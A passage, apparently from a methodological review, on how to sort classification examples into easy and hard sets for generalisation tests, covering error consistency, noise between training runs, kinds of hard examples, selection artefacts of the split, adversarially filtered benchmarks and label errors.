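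Independent errors on equally difficult images could not produce this pattern. The 13 networks averaged 69% accuracy. If each had an independent 69% chance of getting any image right, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% of the images (0.69¹³) and all wrong on practically none. Label errors explain only a small part of the impossible images. The pattern also appeared in an artificial dataset of noise images whose classes differed only in how strongly the pixels varied, so it isn't limited to photographs. People can partly predict which images are trivial and which are impossible. Nine observers looked at pairs of ImageNet images, one of each kind, and correctly picked the easier one 81% of the time.

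To measure how far two models agree, Meding and colleagues use error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Their expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. For two models that are each 70% accurate, it is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If they agree on 87.4% of the images, κ is (0.874 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.7. κ is 0 when the models share no more errors than chance would produce, and 1 when they err on exactly the same images.

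The ResNet-18 variants had a κ of about 0.7 with the standard version, whichever setting the researchers had changed. Switching to a different architecture changed κ about as little as allowing small random variations in the hardware's calculations. The researchers then removed the trivial and impossible images and recalculated κ without retraining any models. It fell sharply, to close to 0 for many pairs.

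Some of this fall was inevitable, because the pair agreed on every removed image. With only two models, the remaining images would all have been ones they disagreed on. With 11 or 13, a pair can still agree on many of the remaining images, as long as some other model disagrees with them, so the size of the fall is informative. Most of the models' agreement came from the easiest and hardest images. A tester who replaces the models used for sorting can therefore expect much the same images at either extreme, but a rather different order in the middle.

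The one-error rule is a poor choice for ImageNet because it would put 54% of the images in the hard set, although nearly four fifths of those are classified correctly by at least one of the 11 models.

*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020) compared repeated runs of the same method with runs of different methods. FGVC, or fine-grained visual categorisation, is the task of telling apart similar categories such as bird species. The paper grouped test images by how many of five models classified them correctly. On a collection of 200 bird species, all five runs of the weakest method were right on 73% of the images. The share that no run got right was 6% to 9%, depending on the method. This group was larger than any of the groups that exactly one, two or three runs got right, so here too the images tended to be ones that either every run or no run got right.

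About 4% of the labels in this collection were wrong. After Anderson and colleagues corrected them and dropped images of other species, all five runs of the best method agreed on the correct label for 86.3% of the images, but every method still had 4% to 7% that no run labeled correctly.

Anderson and colleagues then used one run each of five different methods. The group of images that every model got right and the group that every model got wrong both shrank, but neither disappeared. Repeated runs of one method therefore overestimate how many examples are easy or impossible for models in general. Some of the images that every run of one method got wrong were classified correctly by another method, and combining models raised accuracy on the original collection to as much as 95.34%.

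### Noise between runs

A network's starting weights and the order of its training examples are random, so the same design can classify an image correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured how much this randomness affects difficulty scores in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. They trained the same 20-layer network 40 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and calculated several scores for each training image, including the network's average accuracy on the image over the course of training and the number of times it went from classifying the image correctly to misclassifying it.

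Difficulty scores were unstable even when averaged over five runs. Between two sets of five runs, the median image's rank shifted by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 training images. When Kwok and colleagues split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of them changed halves between the two sets of runs. Harder images generally varied more from run to run than easy ones, which is a problem for a test that depends on a well-defined hard set.

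Averaging over more runs makes difficulty scores less noisy, but switching to another score doesn't. Kwok and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores they compared, so most scores measure largely the same thing. But when they used this dimension as a score, it was about as noisy as the individual scores.

More runs of the same architecture can't remove that architecture's effect on the scores. Kwok and colleagues picked the eight images whose difficulty depended most on architecture and used only their scores to predict whether a network was a ResNet or a VGG. For most kinds of score, the predictions were correct for every held-out run. Predictions from eight random images were less accurate, and those from the eight images least sensitive to architecture were no better than chance. Some images are therefore consistently hard for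 one family of networks but not for another.

Small networks can be used to find images that are hard for large ones. Albiero and colleagues calculated confusion scores on ImageNet from three runs of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. They examined the errors of 18 publicly available models from the ResNet, RegNet and vision transformer families, some of them much larger than ResNet-50. All 18 made more errors on images with higher scores. The scores correlated very strongly with those from a ResNet with three times as many layers, and somewhat less strongly with those from a large RegNet. In a separate run of ordinary training, a ResNet-50 misclassified 25% of the images with scores below 5 and 81.9% of the rest.

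A tester can sort examples with networks that take little compute to train, even if the classifier under test is much larger. Three runs gave less noisy results than one, especially for the highest scores, which few images receive. Albiero and colleagues also concluded that the score should average over at least 20 epochs. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, so the difficulty ranking transfers between model sizes better than the boundary between easy and hard does.

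A scoring model still has to be reasonably good at the task. Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, trained one scoring network on all of CIFAR-10's training images and another on a tenth of them. The first reached 81% accuracy and the second about 53%. They used each network's difficulty scores to sort the test images into five bins, and measured an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on each bin.

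| Scoring network | Easiest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Hardest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 64.00% | 52.25% | 44.45% | 35.50% | 29.60% |
| Trained on a tenth | 44.75% | 42.25% | 42.95% | 42.65% | 43.40% |

The first network's scores separated the images well, but the second network's bins were nearly interchangeable. The accuracies are oddly low, given that the paper reports about 89% for a fully trained network of the same kind. The contrast between the rows is therefore more trustworthy than the individual figures.

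The scoring formula may have increased the contrast. Kommalage and colleagues multiply 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, by a measure of how concentrated the remaining probability is on a single wrong class. If a network spreads its probability evenly over all ten classes, this measure is 0, so the image counts as perfectly easy even though the network cannot tell which class it belongs to. A poorly trained network probably produces many such cases. Instance hardness from the same network might have kept more of the signal, but the network was 53% accurate, so many of its errors would have come from too little training rather than from the images.

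Language models have a further source of noise, because their answers can change without retraining. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put 2,365 science questions to 15 models under 32 configurations, which differed in the wording of the prompt, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. For each model, the study calculated the reliability of the questions' difficulty scores, which is the share of variation in the scores that reflects lasting differences between questions. Reliability was between 0.04 and 0.65 for scores from one configuration. For scores averaged over all 32, it was at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

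Random sampling of a language model's words also adds noise to difficulty scores. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) assigned difficulty labels to questions by sampling 32 answers to each. It then measured the overlap between sets of questions, which is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The sets from two separately trained models had an overlap of 0.751. Two rounds of sampling from the same model produced sets with an overlap of only 0.798, so about four fifths of the difference between training runs would have appeared without any retraining. With 128 answers per question, the proportion was still about 74%, although this figure comes from a single pair of runs. An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so it doesn't have this problem.

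### Choosing the sorting models

Pooling several algorithms gives a better score than using one. Smith and colleagues compared their scores with a combination of measurements taken from the data, such as the share of an example's nearest neighbours that belong to another class. Instance hardness from all nine algorithms correlated with this combination at 0.89, while the error rates of individual algorithms correlated with it at between 0.63 and 0.80. Part of the advantage comes from averaging 45 results instead of five, which reduces noise whether or not the algorithms differ.

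The benefit of averaging follows a standard formula from educational testing. If one measurement has a reliability of r, the average of n equally good measurements has a reliability of

r_n = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.65, five measurements are enough for a reliability of 0.90. With r = 0.3, it takes 21.

Repeated runs of one design only reduce the noise between runs. Let A be the variance of an example's score between designs and B the variance between runs of the same design. The average over D designs with R runs each has a variance of

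A/D + B/(D × R)

Twelve runs of one design give A + B/12, while one run each of 12 designs gives A/12 + B/12. For a fixed number of networks, more designs are therefore better than more runs if the tester wants to know what is hard for models in general. Runs of a single design are the right choice only if the tester wants to know what is hard for that design. Published scores don't always follow this principle. Carlini and colleagues used 11 architectures for ImageNet, but their networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differed only in their random starting weights.

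Smith and Martinez (2013), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks*, likewise consider the number of algorithms less important than whether they represent the ones in common use. Their selection method would also work for neural networks. One would train more candidates than needed, measure how often each pair gives different answers, and keep one from each group of similar models. By this standard, the digit study's seven networks were numerous enough for a rough sort but not very varied, since all were convolutional.

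The number of models a tester needs also depends on the threshold. Suppose an image counts as hard if a majority of the sorting models get it wrong. An image that 30% of all suitable models would miss belongs in the easy group, but seven randomly chosen models have a 13% chance of sorting it as hard. With 21 models, the chance is 3%. Five to ten competent models of different designs should therefore be enough to find the clearest easy and hard images, but a tester who sets the threshold near the middle of the range needs about 20.

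With few models, it is safer to put an example in the easy set only if every model gets it right and in the hard set only if most get it wrong, and to leave out the rest. Under the digit study's rule, an image that a typical network misses one time in ten has a 52% chance of entering the hard set. If at least four of the seven networks had to miss it, the chance would be 0.3%. The stricter rule makes the hard set smaller, which matters on a collection as easy as MNIST.

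## Why an example is hard: boundary cases, errors, rarities and ambiguity

With enough varied sorting models, a tester can find out which examples are hard for models in general. An error count doesn't show why they are hard, which matters because the easy-to-hard test is supposed to examine behaviour near the border between classes. Some researchers assume that hard examples lie there. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a language model judged four times whether each training prompt was harmful, and the researchers took the prompts it got right two or three times to be close to its decision boundary. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages several difficulty scores into one number for mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical examples alike.

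### Five kinds of hard digit

Suppose several networks misclassify each of the following images.

| Kind | Example | Do people agree on the digit? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary example | A nine with a small gap at the top of its loop, labelled "nine" | Yes | A more exact boundary between fours and nines |
| Ambiguous example | A shape halfway between a four and a nine, labelled "nine" | No | A label that records both readings |
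| Mislabelled example | A clear nine labelled "three" | Yes, but not with the label | Correcting the label |
| Rare variety | A 1 with serifs, labelled "one" | Yes | More training images of that variety |
| Outlier | A blot labelled "five" | No, and some see no digit at all | Rejecting the image |

Only the first and fourth images fairly test what a classifier has learned, because only they have a right answer that matches the label. The kinds of hard example can overlap. A 1 with a long bar at its foot is a rare variety, but it may also lie close to the twos. Label errors are more common between similar classes. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) gives the example of a car, which is more likely to be mislabelled "truck" than "dog". That paper sorts hard examples into mislabelled, outlying and atypical examples but has no separate type for correctly labelled examples near a boundary.

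Only people can tell a boundary example from an ambiguous one. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits when shown a digit image. About six people saw each image. On a sample of MNIST, the annotators were unanimous on 60% of the images, and their majority answer differed from the original label on about 3%. The 60% seems low for such clean images, but one "unsure" about a second digit may have been enough to break unanimity. On a sample of Ambiguous-MNIST, a dataset of images that a neural network generated by blending two digits, the annotators were unanimous on only 19%, and their majority answer differed from the original label on about 33%.

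Images that divide people aren't always hard for a network. Pavlovic and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the original labels of each collection. On MNIST, it correctly classified 94% of the images that people labelled unanimously and 72% of the rest. On Ambiguous-MNIST, it got 90% and 88%. The Ambiguous-MNIST labels came from another model's predictions, and a network can apparently learn to reproduce these even where people see something else. Counting the network's errors would therefore miss many of the ambiguous images in that collection.

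The share of hard examples that are mislabelled varies between datasets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied preference data, which record which of two answers people prefer. Training on the hardest examples made a language model worse, and flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so the paper concludes that label errors weren't the main cause of the harm. However, flipping every label in a group corrects more labels than it spoils only if over half were wrong, so a substantial minority could still have been mislabelled.

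### Measuring the distance to the boundary

A tester can look for boundary examples directly by measuring how far each example is from the boundary. Carlini and colleagues did this in two ways. The first is adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the network's answer:

adversarial distance = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here f(x) is the class the network gives to image x, and δ lists the change to each pixel. This is the image's margin, measured in pixel values.

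The distance depends on how one measures the size of a change. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Under the usual definition of length, the square root of the sum of squares, changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives a distance of 1, and so does changing one pixel by 1. If only the largest change to any pixel counts, the distances are 0.1 and 1. For a neural network, a program searches for the smallest change by following the network's gradients. The program may not find the smallest change, so the measured distance is an upper limit on the true distance.

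The second measure is holdout retraining. Carlini and colleagues train a network as usual, then continue training it on data they had held back, at a lower learning rate, until the loss stops falling. They compare the network's probabilities for an example before and after, using the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the old and new probabilities of class i. If the probability of "nine" falls from 0.99 to 0.98 and "four" takes up the rest, D is 0.007. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.6, D is 0.54. Training the second network from scratch would be simpler, but the randomness of training then made the rankings unstable.

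Adversarial distance is how far an example must move to cross the boundary. Retraining moves the boundary instead, which is most likely to change the answers for examples close to it. Carlini and colleagues found that the two measures correlated very strongly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures in ten classes. Retraining might therefore substitute for adversarial distance in tasks such as translation, where it is unclear what counts as a small change to the input.

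On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with the models' mean confidence and the agreement between models. Carlini and colleagues suggest that confidence is a good measure of distance from the boundary on a difficult dataset, but not on MNIST, where confidence barely varies. If so, scores based on the models' outputs are a poor way to infer closeness to the boundary on MNIST.

Networks classify images of the digit 1 with extremely high confidence, yet a small change is enough to turn a 1 into another digit, probably because a 1 has so few strokes that a short extra bar makes it look like a 7. Sorting digits by error count would put nearly all 1s in the easy set, so a classifier trained only on easy digits would still see many examples close to a boundary.

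### Memorised exceptions and uncommon submodes

Carlini and colleagues used such disagreements between scores to identify particular kinds of example. This required another score, based on differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training example and adds noise so that a network can't memorise a single example or a small group. An example scores well if networks classify it reliably even with a lot of noise, which they can do only if many other training examples support the same answer.

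*Memorised exceptions* are examples that ordinary networks classify confidently and consistently, although they lie near the boundary and private networks do badly on them. To find them, Carlini and colleagues took the best quarter of examples by confidence and agreement, then kept those in the worse half by both distance to the boundary and privacy score. Among the "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST, they found one picture that looks like a dress, some that look like shorts, and many that look like T-shirts or pullovers. The networks could be confident about such pictures only because they had memorised the labels.

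*Uncommon submodes* are rare varieties of a class. They rank in the worst quarter by the privacy score but in the better half by the other scores. In MNIST, they included every 1 in the training set that had serifs. An ordinary network recognises these 1s confidently, and they lie well away from its boundary, but a private network can't learn them because there are too few.

The two groups behave differently in an easy-to-hard test. If the sorting models haven't trained on the examples they score, they can't have memorised the dress-like shirt and will probably classify it as a dress, which puts it in the hard set. The serif ones probably stay in the easy set, because the sorting models have learned from other serif ones. A rare variety becomes hard when the sorting models have trained on too few examples of it, so its ranking depends on the size of their training set as well as on the image.

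Carlini and colleagues chose the cut-offs of a quarter and a half themselves and judged the resulting groups mainly by eye. The method can therefore find candidates for a person to inspect, but it can't give a reliable count of each kind of example.

### Measures taken from the data

Some measures of difficulty require no neural network. Smith, White and colleagues (2014), in *An Easy to Use Repository for Comparing and Improving Machine Learning Algorithm*, list several that indicate why an example is hard:

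- **k-disagreeing neighbours** is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours that have a different label. With k = 50, a nine on the border with the fours might have 26 nines and 24 fours around it, which gives 0.48. A clear nine labelled "three" would have almost only nines around it, which gives a value near 1.
- **Disjunct size** comes from a decision tree, which divides the data into groups by a series of simple questions. It is the size of the example's group divided by the size of the largest group. If the serif ones form a group of 30 and the largest group has 3,000 images, their disjunct size is 0.01.
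- **Class likelihood** multiplies the probabilities of the example's feature values within its labelled class. It is low for a blot labelled "five", but also for a mislabelled nine. To tell them apart, one can repeat the calculation for the other digits. The nine then gets a high value as a nine, and the blot gets a low value everywhere.

Wan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data Complexity*, applied 15 measures of this type to over 33,000 pieces of code, each labelled as defective or sound. They used 11 learning algorithms to score the difficulty of each piece and found that the main source of difficulty was class overlap, meaning that defective and sound code had similar measurements. Hard examples in such data tend to lie where the classes meet, but many may be ambiguous rather than merely close to the border, since two pieces of code can have the same length and complexity even though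 only one has a defect. A classifier given only the measurements can't tell them apart, though a programmer who read the code might.

### How training treats each group

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, also define their groups from the data alone, then track how a network learns each group. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks. The centroid of a class is the pixel-by-pixel average of its images.

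- **Inliers** are the images closest to the centroid of their class.
- **Boundary points** are the images whose 50 nearest neighbours are most evenly divided between cars and trucks.
- **Input-outliers** are artificial. The researchers took images near the centroid and shifted their pixel values far away from the other class, keeping the correct label.
- **Output-outliers** are images near the centroid with the wrong label.

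Each group had 50 images. Kwag and colleagues wanted to know how the groups fare at the edge of stability, a state that training often reaches. Each training step changes the network's weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. If λ is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, a step multiplies the distance from the lowest point in that direction by about 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if ηλ is below 2, so with η = 0.01 the limit is λ = 200. In practice, the curvature tends to rise to this limit and stay there, while the weights move back and forth across the lowest point without diverging.

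When a network reached the limit, the researchers copied it and halved the copy's learning rate, which moved the copy away from the limit. They compared the two after equal amounts of training, measured as learning rate times number of steps. With a squared-error loss, the network at the limit learned both mislabelled and correctly labelled outliers faster than the copy did, but learned inliers and boundary points more slowly. With a cross-entropy (SoftMax) loss, it learned only the mislabelled images faster, because the loss on correctly labelled outliers had become so small that they hardly affected the weights.

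Most of the input-outliers' advantage disappeared when Kwag and colleagues shifted each image equally far but in its own random direction, so distance from the centroid wasn't enough to produce it. Images that are unusual in the same way pull the weights in the same direction. A group of 1s written with serifs might do this, whereas images with unrelated blots would pull the weights in many directions.

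The same group doesn't always benefit. For cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart than cars and trucks, the boundary points gained the most at the edge and were farther from their centroids than the artificial outliers. With five or ten classes from a low-resolution version of ImageNet, every group learned faster away from the edge. A difficulty score based on how quickly a network learns an example may therefore change with the learning rate, the loss function and the choice of classes. The evidence comes from small networks and artificial outliers, and the groups are based on distances between pixels rather than in a network's latent space.

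### Accuracy profiles

The models used to sort examples by difficulty usually differ in overall accuracy, and counting how many of them misclassify an example ignores which ones did. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) keep this information in an accuracy profile. For a single example, the profile A(p) is the probability that a model with overall accuracy p classifies it correctly. They estimated profiles for CIFAR-10 by training networks 50 times on random samples of the training images and testing them repeatedly during training, which gave them models at many levels of accuracy.

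They distinguish four types of example. Even weak models classify an easy example correctly, so its profile stays near 1. The profile of a hard example stays near 0, since even the best models fail on it. For a compatible example, A(p) is close to p, so a model that is right on 70% of all images has about a 70% chance with this one. A non-monotone example has a profile that falls over part of its range, which means that some better models do worse on it. Kaplun and colleagues add up all the falls:

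non-monotonicity = ∫ max(0, −A′(p)) dp

where A′(p) is the slope of the profile and the integral runs from 0 to 1. If a profile rises to 0.7, falls to 0.4 and then rises to 0.9, its score is 0.3. They call an example non-monotone if the score is above 0.1, and otherwise assign it to whichever of the other three types its profile most resembles.

Wrong labels are one cause of a falling profile. A weak model may mistake a clear nine for a three and so match its wrong label, but a better model will recognise the nine. A second object in the picture is another cause. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Weaker models predict "Dalmatian", while stronger ones also detect the ball and are less likely to predict the label.

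To test whether correctly labelled images can also have falling profiles, Kaplun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-Neg from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They kept only test images that a version of CLIP fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, to try to exclude mislabelled and ambiguous ones. From these, they chose the 100 images per class with the highest non-monotonicity scores for ResNet-18, or 1,000 in all. As networks improved from 60% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on the chosen images fell by about 20 percentage points.

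For ResNet-18, the fall follows partly from how the images were selected. DenseNet-121 provides better evidence because it has a different architecture and was not used to choose the images, yet it showed the same pattern. For networks first trained on ImageNet, however, better performance on CIFAR-10 went with better performance on CIFAR-10-Neg. The fall therefore results from how the networks learned, not from a fixed property of the images.

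Non-monotone examples are a problem for scores that pool several models. Suppose the four weakest of seven networks get one image right, and the four strongest get another right. Both images have three errors, but only the second is likely to become easier as networks improve. The Rasch model can't represent the first image, because it assumes that a more able model always has a better chance of being right. A falling profile also shows that closeness to the boundary can be temporary. As training moves the boundary past an image, the image is close to it for a while but may end up far away on the wrong side.

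### When "hard" can mean "near the boundary"

A hard set consists mainly of boundary examples only if other kinds of hard examples are rare or someone has removed them. This is most plausible when the classes overlap, the labels are reliable and the models used to sort the examples have seen every common variety of each class. An example is more likely to be near the boundary between two similar classes if competent models split between them than if the models all confidently give the same wrong answer, which often points to a wrong label. A split isn't proof, because models may also disagree about a rare variety or an image that people disagree about.

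The digit study's 368 hard images are few enough that a person could look through them in an afternoon and set aside the wrong labels, the blots and the shapes that could be either of two digits. The tester could then measure the adversarial distance of the remaining images on several fully trained networks, and compare each with easy images of the same digit. Comparing them with easy images of all digits would be misleading, because images of the digit 1 are close to a boundary even when they are easy. If the hard images of each digit were consistently closer to the boundary than the easy images of that digit, this would directly support Melde and colleagues' description of the hard images as lying near the decision boundary.

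## How the split itself produces part of the accuracy drop

Part of the accuracy drop in an easy-to-hard test comes from how the tester builds the two sets. An image enters the hard set because at least one sorting model got it wrong, so some loss of accuracy is certain before any network trains on the easy images. Removing the hard images also leaves fewer to train on, and some hard images are mislabeled. The digit study's published figures are enough to estimate how large some of these effects could be.

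### A ceiling on the sorting models' accuracy

If K sorting models each classify N hard images, they give K × N answers. At least N of these are wrong, because every hard image has at least one wrong answer. Therefore

average accuracy on the hard set ≤ (K × N − N) / (K × N) = (K − 1) / K

When seven models are used to sort the images, their average accuracy on the hard set can be at most 85.7%, however many hard images there are, because at least one model misses each image. All seven score 100% on the easy set, since an image only counts as easy if they all get it right. The sorting therefore guarantees an average gap of at least 14.3 percentage points between the two sets, even for models trained on both easy and hard images. A stricter rule for hard images widens the gap. If at least t of the K models must miss an image for it to count as hard, the maximum average accuracy on the hard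 set is (K − t) / K, or 42.9% when four of the seven must miss it.

CNN2 reached 84.7%, the best accuracy that Melde and colleagues report for a network trained only on easy digits. The seven fully trained networks used to sort the images could have averaged at most one point higher on their own hard set. The 84.7% alone therefore isn't evidence that leaving out the hard images did any harm.

The ceiling applies only to the average of the runs that did the sorting, so a single one of those runs can exceed it. All of a sorting network's test errors fall in the hard set, so a network with 50 errors in 10,000 images gets 318 of the 368 hard images right, or 86.4%, and one with 20 errors gets 94.6%. A new run has no ceiling, because its errors were not used to choose the hard images. Judging by the MNIST networks of An and colleagues, a new run of CNN2 on the full training set would probably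 score well above 85.7% on the hard images.

### Errors that happen by chance

Suppose that all 10,000 test images are equally hard, and that each of the seven networks misclassifies 0.5% of them, independently of the others. That error rate is plausible for MNIST. The chance that all seven get an image right is 0.995⁷, or 96.55%. The chance that exactly one network misses it is 7 × 0.005 × 0.995⁶, or 3.40%, which leaves 0.05% for two or more misses. The tester would label about 345 images as hard, and only about 5 of them would have more than one miss.

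The digit study found 368 images that at least one network misclassified. Networks that each erred independently on 0.53% of images would produce that number even if every image were equally hard. This is certainly not what happened, since networks share many of their errors, as Meding and colleagues found on ImageNet, and some of the 368 digits look ambiguous even in print. But the total isn't enough to work out how many of the images are hard and how many a single network missed by chance. That requires knowing how many images were missed by one network, how many by two, and so on.

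The next table compares the case of equally hard images with an invented one where the networks are just as accurate overall. In the second case, each network misclassifies 0.1% of 9,900 ordinary images and 40% of the other 100. The table also gives the expected accuracy of a new network of the same kind.

| Sorting networks that missed the image | Number of images, all equally hard | New network's accuracy | Number of images, 100 much harder | New network's accuracy |
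|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,655 | 99.5% | 9,834 | 99.9% |
| One | 340 | 99.5% | 82 | 93.5% |
| Two or more | 5 | 99.5% | 84 | 60.1% |

If all images are equally hard, the sorting networks average 85.5% on the hard set and a new network scores 99.5%, the same as on the easy set, so the whole drop comes from the selection. If 100 images are much harder than the rest, the sorting networks average 70% on the hard set and a new network scores about 77%. Most of the drop then occurs because the images are harder, but it is still nearly seven points larger when measured with the sorting networks.

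Melde and colleagues could have distinguished these cases with numbers they already had. The average number of misses per hard image is the total number of errors divided by 368. If the seven networks made about 53 errors each, nearly every hard image was missed only once, and if they made about 105 each, the average was two misses. The paper gives neither the error counts per image nor the test accuracies of the seven networks.

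### A sorting model's own vote

Benchmark builders often sort questions by difficulty too, and then compare models on the hard ones, sometimes including models that did the sorting. Li (2026) proved in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the resulting hard set. For example, under the digit study's rule, an image that the other six networks all get right is hard if the seventh misses it and easy otherwise, so the seventh network's vote can only add its own failures to the hard set.

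To measure the disadvantage, Li replaces the model with an outside one and sorts again. The model's score on the hard set then rises by

[e × a + l × (1 − a)] / n

where n is the size of the original hard set, e is the number of images that were hard only because of the model's vote, l is the number that become hard only because of its replacement's vote, and a is the model's accuracy on the new hard set. None of these quantities can make the result negative. Suppose a network missed 60 of 368 hard images, for a score of 83.7%. Replacing it removes 30 images that only this network had missed, and adds 30 that only its replacement missed. The network now has 30 errors in 368 images and scores 91.8%, although none of its answers has changed.

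The disadvantage shrinks as more models vote. Li used stored answers to BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and kept the tasks that fewer than half the models on a randomly chosen panel had solved. A panel member lost 4.07 percentage points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

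When Li sorted the programming tasks by the models' answers to one prompt format and scored the same models on their answers to another, about a third of the accuracy loss remained. Models that had not voted also lost 0.66 points relative to comparable models when four of the eight panel members came from their model line. These results come from random panels and only two benchmarks, and the two prompt formats share the same tasks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to image classifiers. But they suggest that retraining a sorting network from a new random start gives a less independent test than switching to another design.

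### Adversarially filtered test sets

Adversarial filtering means using a model to filter a test set so that it becomes harder. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied it with 18 language models and four collections of text questions in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). To use each model as the filter, they first trained it on a small part of the training data, then fitted many simple classifiers to its internal vectors, each on a different random subset. They removed the test examples that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the procedure until a round removed few examples.

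Filtering with a stronger model left a test set that was harder for nearly every model. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, they all scored between about 35% and 45%, not far above guessing. A few examples could then change a model's rank, and the ranking also depended on which filter was used.

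Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was tested on a set that the same pretrained model had filtered, and none rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested copies separately from the copies used for filtering, so this is further evidence that a new run of a sorting model keeps part of the disadvantage. They also looked at questions that people had written specifically to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. It scored markedly below chance on them, so its score mainly reflects how people chose the questions. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring the difficulty of a filtered set with the models that filtered it.

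The MMLU-Pro benchmark shows a similar pattern. It leaves out MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and four of those eight models belonged to the Llama-2 line. Li compared 154 systems on the remaining questions and on the full set, and found 36 pairs whose order clearly reversed. In every pair, the system that fell behind was descended from a Llama-2 model. The questions were also reviewed after filtering, and Li can't separate the effect of the review from that of the filter.

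### Fewer training images

According to the paper, the digit study's easy-only training set had 9,632 images instead of 60,000. A network would probably have done somewhat worse with so few images even if they had been chosen at random.

Counting training time in epochs adds to the problem, because an epoch on a small set contains fewer training steps. In 7 epochs on the easy set, a network processes about 67,000 images, slightly more than one pass through the original training set. In 100 epochs, it processes as many as in 16 passes. CNN2's 37.2% accuracy on hard images after 7 epochs may therefore be due more to short training than to the absence of hard images from the training set. The comparison of silhouette entropies has the same weakness, because the networks are trained for equal numbers of epochs.

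A size-matched control deals with the first difference, and some studies of mathematics training for language models use one. The tester should also give both networks the same number of training steps and images per step to deal with the second.

### Wrong labels in the hard set

The sorting puts most mislabelled images in the hard set, so their share there is much larger than in the collection as a whole.

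MNIST has few known label errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had a network assign probabilities to the ten digits for each test image. They used cross-validation so that the network never scored an image it had trained on. They then showed the 100 images with the least plausible labels to five people each. For 85 images, at least three of the five agreed with the original label. Of the other 15, ten clearly showed a different digit, three showed neither the labelled digit nor the one the network proposed, and two had no majority answer.

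Even if all 15 are in the digit study's hard set, they make up only 4.1% of its 368 images, and the ten clear errors make up 2.7%. If CNN2's 84.7% accuracy was measured on 917 images, the count consistent with that percentage, the network missed 140 of them, and known label errors can account for at most 15. The true number of label errors could be higher, because people checked only the flagged images. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts check a sample of the unflagged images, and 16% of those had a label problem.

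A stricter rule for choosing the hard set lets in fewer images that were missed by chance, but it makes wrong labels a larger share of the set. If the tester required two misses and this left 84 images, as in the invented case above, 15 wrong labels would be 18% of the set. In Guo's study of ImageNet, most of the images that every classifier missed had wrong labels.

Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet networks only on images whose labels people had corrected. With the original labels, the large network NASNet ranked first and ResNet-18 last. With the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet 29th. The corrections hardly changed the order across the whole test set, but a hard set contains a much larger share of the affected images.

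Difficult text questions have the same problem. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a closer check of 99 physics questions from the collection found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

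Checking the questions that many models get wrong is an easy way to look for labeling errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly and found two errors in the answer keys. The remaining questions were difficult, depended on images, or referred to other questions that the models couldn't see. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a similar check of 27 items on which every text-generating model in a panel disagreed with the reference answer. Some of these items had wrong labels, and others were a matter of opinion.

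Removing wrong labels doesn't remove every doubtful image. For two of their datasets, Phang and colleagues had separate judgements of each example from five people. The stronger the filter, the less these people agreed about the examples that remained. Some of those examples may have been ambiguous, and others just easy to get wrong through carelessness.

### Failures that new models share

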